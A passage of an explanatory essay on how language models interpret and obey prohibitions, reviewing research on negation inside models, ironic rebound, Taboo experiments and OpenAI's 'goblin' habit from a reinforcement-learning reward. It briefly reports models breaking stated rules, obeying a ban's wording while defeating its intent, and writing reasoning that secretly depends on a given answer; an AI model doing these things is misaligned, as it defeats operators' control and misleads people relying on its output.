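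Text alone is enough to predict these ratings well. Kruszewski and colleagues represented each noun as a list of numbers, based on the words that occur near it in a corpus of 2.8 billion words, and calculated how similar the two lists in each pair were. This similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with the human ratings (1 would be a perfect match). The researchers' own ratings of the same sentences had a only slightly higher correlation, 0.89. Dropping more than half of the pairs beforehand for inconsistent ratings had made the task easier. Still, a program that learns only from text can evidently pick up much of what people use to interpret "not".

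The rest of the sentence also affects what counts as a good alternative. "This is not a castle, it is a prince" is bizarre, but "there is no castle here, but there is a prince" is reasonable, because people expect a castle where there is a prince. The alternative in the first sentence has to be something a person could mistake for a castle, while in the second it has to come from the same kind of situation. A prohibition on diagnosis could likewise suggest something that resembles a diagnosis, such as a list of common causes, or something else that happens in a consultation, such as a referral.

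Kruszewski and colleagues also discuss negated activities, which are closer to prohibitions than negated nouns are. After "I do not want to watch a movie this afternoon", the continuation "I want to study" fits better than "I want to become an architect", presumably because only studying would fill an afternoon. They conjecture that similarity still determines the alternatives, but in a much broader sense, and they leave open whether their method could capture this broader similarity.

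They propose that negation rules out one possibility and also reweights the others by how similar they are to it. They didn't build a full model of this, but it would change the arithmetic for the dizzy user. When the diagnoses were removed and the other replies kept in proportion, referrals were the most common reply, at 50%. If general facts get triple weight because they are most like a diagnosis, their original 15% counts as 45, against 20 for referrals, 4 for refusals and 1 for changes of subject. Facts then become the most common reply, at 45/70, or 64%.

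This preference for similar alternatives causes particular trouble for prohibitions. The replies most like a diagnosis are the most natural replacements for one, but they are also the replies the rule's author is most likely to have wanted to forbid. "This sounds like orthostatic hypotension, but only a doctor can confirm it" is very close to a diagnosis, and a company worried about lawsuits would not want it. For the recipe app, the relevant similarity is to other things such an app might do. A listener who doesn't know the purpose of a prohibition can therefore easily choose the wrong contrast set.

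### Why a denial brings up what it denies

Negation also draws attention to the thing it denies. In *A Natural History of Negation*, the linguist Laurence Horn examines why people use affirmative and negative statements so differently when the two are symmetrical in logic. Part of the reason is grammatical. A negative statement contains its affirmative counterpart, as Horn and a co-author point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Negation*. When the American president Richard Nixon insisted "I am not a crook", his listeners had to understand the words "a crook" to know what he was denying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea of an asymmetry to Plato, who thought negative sentences less specific and less informative than affirmative ones.

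People also rarely deny what nobody would have believed. Kruszewski and colleagues describe how two psychologists, Wason and Clark, disagreed about this. Wason held that "the whale is not a fish" is easier to understand than "the whale is not a motorcycle", because people might take a whale for a fish. Clark's theory predicted the opposite, because the difference between a whale and a motorcycle is easier to detect. Later experiments favoured Wason, since negative sentences were easier to understand in a variety of settings when the two things compared were similar.

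The same expectation applies to prohibitions. An employee who reads "do not mention the lawsuit" learns that there is a lawsuit and that staff might otherwise have mentioned it. Pharmacy staff told not to mention motorcycles would be puzzled, and some would look for a reason.

Psychologists disagree about when people interpreting "not X" think of alternatives to X. Some think the alternatives come to mind automatically. Others think people at first only cancel X, and look for alternatives later if they need to. Both sides accept that the alternatives affect how people eventually understand the sentence.

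### What happens inside a language model

Studies of BERT and similar language models from around 2019 disagreed about whether pretraining teaches a model much about negation. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated what newer models do internally when they complete sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A model can complete many factual sentences by adding up associations. For example, "Colosseum" and "country" both favour "Italy". This doesn't work for negation, because "not" can precede anything, so it favours no particular answer, while "amphibian" favours the wrong answer, "frog".

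The researchers considered two hypotheses about how a model processes "not an amphibian". Under the suppression hypothesis, the model raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers the scores of amphibians. Under the construction hypothesis, it first builds an internal representation of the whole phrase, something close to "mammal", which raises the scores of particular answers. Earlier work on the internals of language models had mostly found evidence of suppression, whereas some neuroscience research suggests that people use construction.

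The difference affects how a model chooses among the options a prohibition leaves open. Pure suppression would leave the model's existing preferences among the remaining animals unchanged, while construction would add a new one.

Zhou and colleagues wrote 162 questions and put each into four templates, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair differ only in a word such as "not" or "cannot", and each has a different correct answer. For every prompt, the researchers checked which of the two answers the model scored higher. They also checked whether adding the negation moved the scores in the right direction, even if the wrong answer stayed ahead. The table gives their results for six models with publicly available parameters, in per cent:

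| Model | Correct on positive prompts | Correct on negated prompts | Scores moved the right way | Correct on negated prompts with late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

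The models were almost always right on the positive prompts and right only about half the time on the negated ones, yet the negation nearly always moved the scores in the right direction. In an invented example of how this can happen, "bird" scores 4 points higher than "dog" after "An animal that can fly is a", but only 1 point higher after "An animal that cannot fly is a". The scores are logarithmic, so "bird" goes from about 55 times as likely as "dog" to about 2.7 times as likely. "Cannot" has a large effect, but "bird" is still more likely. "An animal that cannot fly is a bird" is one of the mistakes that Zhou and colleagues observed.

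The researchers tested copies of OLMo-2 from different stages of its pretraining to check whether an accuracy of around 50% meant that the models were guessing. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early on, then recovered and levelled off. Guessing wouldn't produce that fall, so the models probably learn early to favour the positive answer and later only partly correct for it.

The mistakes come from attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. A model processes text in a series of layers, each with its own attention. In the later layers, some of this attention makes words associated with "fly" more likely, whether or not "cannot" comes first. When Zhou and colleagues disabled attention from a chosen layer onwards, letting each token draw only on itself and a meaningless marker at the start of the text, accuracy on the negated prompts rose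 by between 8 and 21 percentage points. They chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts, so these gains are somewhat optimistic, and about a third of the answers were still wrong. But the experiment shows that the models had often computed the right answer by the middle layers, and that later processing overrode it.

The researchers then traced how models process negation, mainly in a version of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. By the fourth layer, they could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal state at the negated word whether a "not" had come before it. Around layer 14, attention carries the result to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Disabling attention around that layer sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, whereas disabling it around layer 17, where the shortcut operates, improved accuracy.

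Zhou and colleagues looked at which words attention promoted. When the prompt said "not a gas", attention promoted "solid". For "not in Asia", it promoted "America", and for places not near the ocean, "inland". A separate language model judged whether any of the ten most promoted words related to the negated phrase as a whole. In more than 80% of the prompts, at least one did in at least one of the layers they examined. They ran a similar test on the ten words that attention suppressed most, and found words related to the negated thing itself in more than 30% of the prompts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both suppression and construction, and that construction plays the larger role.

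This test is lenient, since one related word in one layer is enough to pass, but it was about equally lenient towards both hypotheses, so the difference between them is probably real. Components in later layers gave some further support. For a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one such component promoted "Windows" and ".exe". The researchers found components they could interpret this way for only 8 of the roughly 20 prompts they inspected by hand.

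"America" is the most interesting of these words because Africa and Europe aren't in Asia either, so somewhere in its middle layers the model has gone from "not in Asia" to one of several places that fit. People do much the same when they hear "not a dog" and think of a wolf. If prohibitions work similarly, a model that reads "do not give a diagnosis" may represent a fairly specific alternative, such as a referral. That alternative would depend on what the model has learned to associate with not diagnosing, and might differ from the permitted reply that was most likely before the prohibition was added.

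That is an extrapolation, because Zhou and colleagues tested factual sentences with one-word endings, and the first half of each sentence often left only a few sensible answers. They studied explicit markers such as "not", but not words like "unhappy", "seldom" or "nobody". They also didn't test commands, which have their own problems. For example, models tend to use a word after being told not to use it.

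*Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* (Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell if one statement follows from another, using paired examples that differ in negation. The results suggest that larger models handle negation better, which contradicts some earlier work. Accuracy was higher in languages with a relatively fixed word order, such as English, than in Czech or German. A prohibition that works in an English prompt may therefore be less reliable when translated.

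### When "not" has more than one correct reading

A model can process "not" correctly and still interpret it differently from the person who wrote it. Suppose a pharmacy tells its assistant, "Do not recommend a medicine that is not approved for children", and the assistant finds no record of approval for a certain cough syrup. If the assistant treats the missing record as showing that the syrup is not approved, the prohibition covers it. Logicians call this reading "negation as failure". If the assistant treats the matter as undecided, it should check before it says anything. The uncertainty comes from the second "not", which is part of the condition that determines which medicines the prohibition covers.

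Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested whether models can follow whichever reading of "not" a prompt specifies. They generated sets of rules containing loops, because the readings give different results for loops. A simple loop has two rules, "the pump is faulty if the valve is not" and "the valve is faulty if the pump is not". These rules are consistent with two accounts, one in which the pump is faulty and one in which the valve is.

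A loop of three can have no consistent account at all. Suppose Ann comes to dinner if Bob doesn't, Bob comes if Cleo doesn't, Cleo comes if Ann doesn't, and nobody comes for any other reason. If Ann comes, then Cleo doesn't, so Bob does, so Ann doesn't. If Ann doesn't come, then Cleo does, so Bob doesn't, so Ann does. The four readings that Bao and colleagues tested give these answers:

| Reading | When the answer is yes | Is the pump faulty? | Does Ann come? |
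|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | It holds in at least one consistent account | yes | no |
| Sceptical | It holds in every consistent account | no | yes, as there is no account in which it fails |
| Well-founded | The rules establish it without relying on a loop | undetermined | undetermined |
| Negation as failure | A step-by-step search proves it | the search never ends | the search never ends |

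Each model answered questions about 120 sets of rules, once under each of the four readings and once with no reading specified. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both frontier models, followed the specified reading every time. OpenAI's older o4-mini scored 98 to 100% on three of the readings but 81% on the well-founded one, mainly because it answered "false" when the correct answer was "undetermined". Three open models did much worse. Depending on the reading, Qwen2.5-coder 32B scored 59 to 74%, DeepSeek-R1 32B 31 to 72%, and Llama3-8B 31 to 67%.

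The two weaker open models had trouble mostly with choosing a reading. Llama3-8B scored 78% and DeepSeek-R1 81% when all four readings gave the same answer, but both scored between 30 and 52% on equally large sets of rules where the readings gave different answers. When Bao and colleagues put the same rules in four different orders, all three open models changed their answers in 54 to 67% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never did.

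Few people who write prompts think to specify a reading, so the frontier models' behaviour without one bears more directly on prompts. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on all 120 sets. They gave a definite answer only when at least one consistent account existed and all such accounts agreed. Otherwise, they said the matter could not be determined. This policy is cautious and sensible, but it doesn't match any of the four readings. A lawyer or pharmacist whose field uses one of those readings would sometimes get the wrong answer from a very capable model, and could probably prevent this by stating the reading in the prompt.

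Bao and colleagues also tried to help the weaker models. The most effective method was to have the model translate the rules into code and let a separate program apply the reading. This raised the open models' accuracy on a different set of puzzles from 49–62% to 74–95%. Asking the model to state what was true at each step before answering also helped, but less. Fine-tuning a small model, Gemma-3-4B, raised its accuracy from 41% to 91% on new puzzles told in the same style of story as its training examples. On abstractly worded versions of the same puzzles, its score fell from 30 to 28 out of 44. The model had apparently learned to apply the reading only in the kind of story it was trained on.

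The gap between the frontier and open models partly reflects size and age. The open models have 8 to 32 billion parameters and come from 2024 and early 2025, so these results are weak evidence about larger or newer open models. Bao and colleagues tested the frontier models on artificial puzzles of a single size, so a perfect score doesn't guarantee one on a real book of regulations.

### Disagreeing with "should not"

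Researchers who measure how models respond to "not" can run into the same ambiguities as the models. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) put 14 moral dilemmas to 16 models. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from a permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model reads either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store" and has to agree or disagree. Elkins and Chun counted either agreeing with the first statement or disagreeing with the second as endorsing the robbery. Under this scoring, a model with a stable view would have roughly the same endorsement rate for both statements.

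Many models didn't. Across all the dilemmas, four small open models endorsed the action 24% of the time with "should" and 77% with "should not". The rate rose from 25% to 34% for eight American commercial models and fell from 37% to 21% for four Chinese models. With a more complicated sentence, such as "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store", the small models' average across the dilemmas reached 100%, although this wording changes more than just the negation.

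The revised version of the study doesn't support the stronger conclusion suggested by the first version's title, that models treat a prohibition as permission. A 77% endorsement rate for "should not" means that the small models agreed with "should not" only 23% of the time. They agreed with "should" only 24% of the time, so they mostly disagreed with both statements. This is a failure to respond to the negation, which is different from approving of something because a sentence forbids it.

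Disagreeing with both statements can be coherent. Deontic logic writes them as OB p ("p is obligatory") and OB ~p ("not p is obligatory"), and anyone who thinks the act is optional should reject both. To check for this, Elkins and Chun had two people classify a sample of 198 responses, including the reasons the models gave. Only one response treated the act as permissible but not required, so a belief that the act is optional doesn't explain the results.

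The classification showed that the agree/disagree measure overstates endorsement. Of 102 responses that the measure counted as endorsements, 39 (38%) were not, and 25 of those opposed the action. The format may partly explain this, because the models had to give a verdict before their reasons. The measure was least reliable for the small open models, which had produced the most dramatic figures. Elkins and Chun also used the human classifications to estimate endorsement across all the models. Their estimate, which rests on a small sample, was slightly lower for "should not" (26%) than for "should" (34%).

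Some of the instability is still real, and it isn't limited to small models. In the robbery dilemma, the American commercial models' endorsement rate rose from 40% to 98% by the original measure, which agreed fairly well with the human classifications for that group. Making the models' word choice deterministic didn't reduce the instability, so it wasn't just random variation between answers. Reasoning before answering may help. The largest gap between any two wordings was 47 percentage points for the ordinary version of xAI's Grok-4.1 and 20 for the version that reasons first.

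Elkins and Chun tested models' opinions about what other people should do, not whether models comply with instructions. A model's opinions may not predict its compliance. It might disagree with "He should not rob the store" and still refuse to help with a robbery when an operator has forbidden it. Another model might give consistent opinions about whether assistants should diagnose people, yet diagnose a dizzy user after being told not to.

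## Why does a model told not to do something sometimes do it?

A model can interpret a prohibition correctly and still break it. For example, a model told to name the capital of France in one word without using the word "Paris" may still answer "Paris". A prohibition competes with everything in the prompt and in the model's training that makes the forbidden answer likely. The more likely that answer would be without the prohibition, the more often the prohibition fails.

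Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured this competition in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The experiment used 2,500 prompts that each call for one particular word, such as "Spill the ___" for "beans". Some are idioms, some are questions of fact or common sense, and some are deliberately surreal. Rana accepted a prompt only if a separate language model, which never saw the intended word, could work it out from the prompt. Qwen answered each prompt with and without an instruction not to use that word anywhere in its answer. It answered each prompt 16 times with the ban, giving 40,000 answers.

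Rana's measure of the existing preference is P₀, the probability that the answer would begin with the forbidden word if there were no ban:

P₀ = Σ P(v | prompt) × P(the word ends there | prompt, v)

The sum runs over the different ways v of writing the word, such as "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS". The second factor leaves out longer words such as "Parisian". Rana then fitted a curve that predicts how often the model breaks the ban:

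P(breach) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

For a word with a P₀ of 0.10, the exponent is 2.67, e^2.67 is about 14.5, and the predicted breach rate is 1/15.5, or 6%. For a word with a P₀ of 0.95, the exponent is 0.33, e^0.33 is about 1.4, and the rate is 1/2.4, or 42%. The rates that Rana observed follow the same trend:

| P₀ | Number of prompts | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
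| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 44% |

Even in the last row, the model obeyed more than half the time. The curve predicts averages much better than individual prompts, so two words with the same P₀ can have very different breach rates.

The task's design probably raises these rates. Rana chose prompts with a single best answer, told the model to reply with exactly one word, and banned that answer, so the model could obey only by giving a worse one. Rana suggests "the city on the Seine" as a sensible way around a ban on "Paris", but the one-word format rules it out. A ban on "Paris" in a travel article still leaves plenty of good sentences to write, and would probably be easier for a model to obey.

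### Where the ban fails to take hold

Rana sorted the prompts by whether the model used the forbidden word when it always picked the most probable next token. It used the word for 624 prompts (the failures) and avoided it for 1,876 (the successes). Among prompts with a P₀ of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in the successes but only 0.19 in the failures. A word that started at 0.95 would fall to about 0.05 in a typical success and to 0.76 in a typical failure.

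Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, since a prompt counts as a failure only if the forbidden word is still likely after the ban. Where in the model successes and failures diverge is more informative. Rana estimated which word the model would produce if it stopped after each of its 28 layers. The forbidden word appeared only in the last six layers, numbered 22 to 27. Without the ban, its probability rose in almost the same way in both groups. With the ban, its probability peaked around layer 25 in the successes and then fell, while in the failures it kept rising.

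Besides attention, each layer contains a feed-forward network, which processes one position in the text at a time. In the last layer, for words with a high P₀, the feed-forward network added 12.4 points to the forbidden word's score in the failures and 9.7 in the successes. Attention subtracted 0.8 points in the failures and 1.2 in the successes. All else being equal, the roughly 2.8 extra points from the feed-forward network in the failures make the forbidden word about 16 times as likely relative to any other word.

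To test whether these late layers cause the outcome, Rana copied the model's internal state at one layer from the run without the ban into the run with it. In cases where the model had obeyed the ban, copying the state at the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38, undoing part of the ban's effect. Copying the state at any of the first 18 layers changed almost nothing. Zhou and colleagues likewise traced mistakes with negated factual sentences to later layers.

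In the failures, the same copying lowered the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.15, which means the ban had made the word more likely. However, Rana used 250 prompts spread evenly over the five bands of P₀. Words that had been unlikely before the ban, which are the ones for which a ban most often backfires, therefore made up a much larger share of these failures than of failures in general.

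### Does naming a thing make the model say it?

Many people who write prompts believe that telling a model not to use a word makes it more likely to use that word than if there had been no ban. The idea comes from an analogy with the work of the psychologist Daniel Wegner, who asked people not to think of a white bear and found that they kept thinking of one. His ironic process theory says that suppressing a thought requires part of the mind to keep checking for it, which keeps the thought available. According to the theory, the effect should be worst when people are tired or distracted.

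This does happen in Rana's data, but it explains a minority of the failures. The ban raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. It lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough, in another 40% of failures, and by 0.1 or less in the remaining 33%. By these percentages, the ban raised the word's probability in about 410 of the 2,500 prompts, and the model still obeyed in nearly 60% of those. A rise from one in a thousand to one in a hundred makes a word ten times as likely but rarely changes the answer. Some of the smallest rises may be noise, because the same prompt gave slightly different probabilities when Rana ran it in different batches.

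The ban backfired most clearly for words the model was already unlikely to say. When P₀ was below 0.2, the model failed on only 62 of 1,004 prompts, but in those 62 the ban raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. Rana suggests banning a category instead, such as "any cities", but didn't test this. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of naming the word from the effect of the rest of the instruction.

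A different sign of priming did not distinguish failures from successes. The model attended more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to the words "Do not" in 90% of the failures, but it also did so in 93% of the successes. The first version of Rana's paper didn't report how common its warning signs were among successes. The corrected version does, and Rana reran all the experiments after finding several other errors.

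*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that banning a word makes that word more likely, an effect called ironic rebound. The study tested nine open models on 5,000 prompts of the form "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of filler text, and then measured the probability of the forbidden word as the next token. The reported rebound was strongest when the filler was about the same topic.

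The result depends on the baseline. Mann and colleagues used the same ban followed by the longest filler, so "rebound" means that "sheep" is more likely soon after "do not mention sheep" than hundreds of tokens later. Language models tend to repeat recent words, and "sheep" might show the same pattern after "I like sheep". In every model except GPT-OSS-20B, the effect halved within the shortest quarter of the filler lengths, as one would expect if it came mainly from recency. Mann and colleagues also defined a score that compares each prompt with one that omits the ban. That score would be a better test of the popular claim, but their rebound figures don't use it.

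The choice of models matters too. Several of the nine, including GPT-2 Small, have had no training in following instructions, so there is little reason to expect them to treat "do not mention sheep" as a command. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI and one of the two largest in the study, showed little rebound and sometimes the reverse. When Mann and colleagues disabled Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention within each layer) one at a time, 15 to 20 of more than 1,000 heads accounted for at least 80% of the effect.

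Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the forbidden concept in models' internal states. They wrote prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment" and added a request to include a white bear, a ban on mentioning one, a ban on something unrelated such as flowers, or nothing. In an indirect version of the ban, the prompt described the concept without naming it, as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". They trained simple classifiers to detect each concept in the model's internal state and averaged the classifiers' scores, which run from 0 to 1:

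| Model | Concept not mentioned | Indirect ban | Request to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

If the strongest form of Wegner's theory held for these models, the scores would be highest under a ban. Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that the scores are lower under a ban than for a plain request, though a few attention heads did attend more to the concept under a ban. The scores under a ban are still higher than when nothing mentions the concept, but this isn't surprising. A model that has just read about a large white arctic mammal will represent something like a polar bear, whatever it has been asked to do.

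Ramnauth and Scassellati also argue that the suppressed concept affects what the model writes. They report that the models never named the concept when told not to, and named it 10% of the time when the prompt didn't mention it. But they excluded outputs that named the concept, and the zero rate is based on only 375 of 408 outputs. Even if all 33 missing outputs named it, the rate would be about 8%, still slightly below the 10% for prompts that didn't mention it.

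Their evidence for subtler leakage is weak. On a measure of how close the text was in meaning to the concept, outputs scored 0.285 under a ban on the concept, 0.273 with no mention of it, and 0.297 under a ban on something unrelated. If telling a model not to mention flowers brings its description closer to white bears than telling it not to mention white bears does, the shift can't be specific to the forbidden concept.

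### What happens when the ban works

The word game Taboo gives a more practical test of naming. A player describes a word so that others can guess it, without using any of the five related words on the card. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two small open models play with 194 Italian cards. They counted a description as compliant only if it avoided both the forbidden words and other words with the same root.

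When the prompt didn't list the forbidden words, only 25 to 34% of the models' descriptions happened to comply. When it did, Gemma-3-4B complied 91% of the time, and GPT-OSS-20B complied 97% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 72% when it didn't. Human players complied 82% of the time when they described a word spontaneously and 97.5% when they took time to write. Naming the forbidden words therefore prevented far more violations than it caused, although the models would often have used these words anyway. Rana's data suggest that naming a word is riskier when the model would rarely have used it.

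Candussio and colleagues also tried to suppress the forbidden words without naming them. They found the features inside Gemma most strongly associated with each word and pushed the model's internal state away from them. Only 56% of the resulting descriptions avoided the words, compared with 91% when the prompt simply banned them. Keeping a word out of the prompt doesn't help much if the topic suggests it.

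A third method removed the forbidden words and their relatives from the model's options at every step. This is close to the arithmetic for the dizzy user, applied to one token at a time. Compliance rose to 98.5% for Gemma. Most of the remaining errors in both models occurred because the rules did not forbid a description from containing the word it describes. When the models lost their usual vocabulary, they sometimes used that word, which made the game pointless. GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning did this most often.

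The descriptions were also worse when the ban was in the prompt. People guessed the word from 23% of those that Gemma and GPT-OSS-20B wrote this way, and from 38% of those written with the forbidden words removed. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes a model overly cautious, so it says too little. Only eight people took part, so the difference may not be reliable, but a high compliance rate can still include many useless replies.

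Models can also obey the words of a prohibition and keep doing what it was meant to stop. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes an AI companion called Lita, whose instructions forbade poetic and lyrical expression and listed particular words to avoid. In text where the ban applied, the listed words were 9 to 15 times rarer than in Lita's other writing. Unlisted sensory words still appeared about twice as often as in users' messages, even after adjusting for length, and users noticed the style. Ellipsis, which the ban named, remained in 13% of Lita's replies to users. The developer presumably wanted plain speech, but the model mostly treated the list as the whole prohibition. This evidence comes from one open model in one product, and the two kinds of text compared also served different purposes.

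Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, found something similar in written reasoning. To produce training material for other models, they gave a model questions with their answers and asked it to write reasoning that led from each question to its answer. Models tend to work backwards from the answer in this task. A natural remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end.

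With this instruction, the reasoning shared fewer words with the answer. To see whether it also depended less on the answer, Peng and colleagues calculated how uncertain the model was about each next token with the answer hidden, and subtracted its uncertainty with the answer visible. The difference would be zero if the answer had no influence. Under the instruction, the average difference went up, so by this measure the reasoning depended more on the answer, and models trained on the resulting text performed worse. Peng and colleagues, citing Wegner's theory, say the model must keep track of the answer to avoid it. A simpler explanation is that the model still had to arrive at that particular answer, but without using its words.

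### Do larger models have the same problem?

All the figures so far are from models with at most 20 billion parameters, and many of those models are several years old. Larger and newer models follow instructions much better. In *The Instruction Gap* (2026), GPT-4o violated instructions 1,121 times and Gemini 2.0 Flash 1,330 times, compared with 700 for GPT-5 mini and 731 for Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning before answering also helped modestly in the one model tested both ways, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which committed 1,202 violations without reasoning and 1,094 with it.

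Adding more instructions also hurts large models less than small ones. *LIFT* (2026) compares models on documents with many requirements at once. Frontier models lost little accuracy as the rest of the document included more requirements, while smaller models kept getting worse. Every frontier model was close to perfect on some types of instruction, such as those about content or the number of emoji. They did less well on others, such as instructions about code snippets, where Kimi K3 scored 0.98 and the other three frontier models scored between 0.73 and 0.83.

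These two studies measure compliance with instructions of all kinds, so they can't show whether frontier models still follow "do not" less reliably than "do". They make it very unlikely that Rana's specific findings, such as the 44% failure rate for bans on likely words and the cause in layers 22 to 27, apply to a frontier model like GPT-5.5. The general pattern is more likely to carry over. Any model that writes by choosing among probable tokens will break bans on likely words more often than bans on unlikely ones, unless its control over its output is perfect. A frontier model's failure rate may be too low for a small experiment to detect, but even one breach per thousand replies would mean a thousand breaches a day for a product that sends a million replies a day.

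A model can also break a rule because it treats the rule as less binding than its author intended, so better control over its words doesn't guarantee obedience. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) varied the wording of a rule, from "must" through "should" and "recommend" to a plain statement of information, as well as the size of the fine for breaking it. GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 almost always complied, whatever the wording. Grok and DeepSeek complied much less with anything weaker than a command. For these two models, "you should avoid discussing prices" may get a very different result from "you must not discuss prices". Strong wording has limits too, since compliance collapsed across the models when a manager authorised breaking the rule. In that case, the model has conflicting instructions and gives the rule too little weight.

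### OpenAI's goblins

In 2026, OpenAI used a prohibition to control a habit of talking about goblins that its own training had created. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company's models had increasingly used goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1. After that model's launch, "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's replies and "gremlin" 52% more often. The company wasn't particularly alarmed at first.

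With GPT-5.4, the investigators noticed that mentions of goblins were concentrated in replies from Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy came with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. It accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so its replies mentioned them nearly 80 times as often, on average, as other ChatGPT replies.

The goblins came from a reward that OpenAI used in reinforcement learning to encourage the Nerdy style. The instructions for the personality did not call for them. When the investigators compared different replies to the same task, the reward tended to score replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. The reward's designers wanted playful language, and creature metaphors were one playful style that happened to score well.

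OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. If mentions tripled in Nerdy replies, for example, they also roughly tripled elsewhere, from a much lower starting point. OpenAI also describes how the habit could reinforce itself. Reinforcement learning produced replies with more goblins, some of the model's replies became examples for later fine-tuning, and the next model learned from them. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and the investigators identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further examples of the habit, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

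OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Staff testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, immediately noticed the goblins, and OpenAI then added a prohibition to the prompt.

The line, which Willison (2026) reproduces, prohibits the model from talking about the six creatures OpenAI had identified, or any "other animals or creatures", except where what the user asked makes them "absolutely and unambiguously" relevant. According to Gizmodo, the line comes right after an instruction that the tone of the final answer must match the model's personality. Exame's *OpenAI se mobiliza para conter interesse espontâneo do ChatGPT por goblins* (2026) reports that the line appears four times in the source code.

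Without the exception, Codex couldn't discuss the enemies in a fantasy game or fix a program that counts pigeons. But the exception leaves the model to decide what is relevant, and "absolutely and unambiguously" sets a strict standard. The phrase "other animals or creatures" also makes the ban much wider than the habit. It covers frogs and arguably "rubber duck debugging", a programmers' term for explaining a problem aloud to find the mistake. Suggesting this might help a programmer who mentions being stuck, although it isn't unambiguously relevant to the question. The line also doesn't specify what should replace a goblin, so the model could use a plain description or an equally whimsical metaphor about wizards or haunted houses.

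OpenAI calls the line a mitigation, but its post gives no measure of how well it worked. OpenAI published a command that removes the line from Codex, so it could presumably have compared Codex with and without it. The closest thing to a comparison comes from Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that GPT-5.5 used words such as "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" more often there, where no instruction forbade them. Exame adds that the increase was greatest when the model didn't use extended reasoning. This confirms that GPT-5.5 had the habit, but it doesn't show how the line affected it, because people ask different questions on Arena than in Codex.

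Rana's results give some reason to expect a ban on "goblin" to hold in replies about code. The word is unlikely at most points in such a reply, even for a model with this habit, and Rana's much smaller model rarely broke bans on unlikely words. But when it did, the ban itself had usually made the word more likely. The Codex line may do the same, because it names six creatures in prompts that would otherwise mention none. A coding assistant also writes a lot of text, so it has many chances to break the ban. If one reply in 200 contained a goblin, a hundred replies would have a 39% chance of including at least one.

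The line also works only when a prompt includes it. Arena's prompts didn't include it, and neither do the prompts of a business that builds its own product on GPT-5.5, unless the business notices the goblins and writes its own ban. Removing the reward and filtering the data should reduce the habit in later models wherever they are used, without a prohibition in any prompt.

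## When training penalises a behaviour, what replaces it?

OpenAI could also have penalised the word "goblin" during training, which would have made it rarer in every product built on the model. But a penalty that makes one reply less likely makes others more likely, and the developer doesn't directly choose which ones.

### One penalty, worked through

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible output. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

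p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of output i, and the sum runs over all outputs. Suppose a developer penalises output k by lowering log p_k. Training moves each logit in proportion to its effect on log p_k. Since log p_k = z_k − log Σ_j e^(z_j), that effect is 1 − p_k for the logit of k itself and −p_i for the logit of any other output i. One step of size η therefore gives

z_k → z_k − η(1 − p_k)

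z_i → z_i + η p_i, for every other output i

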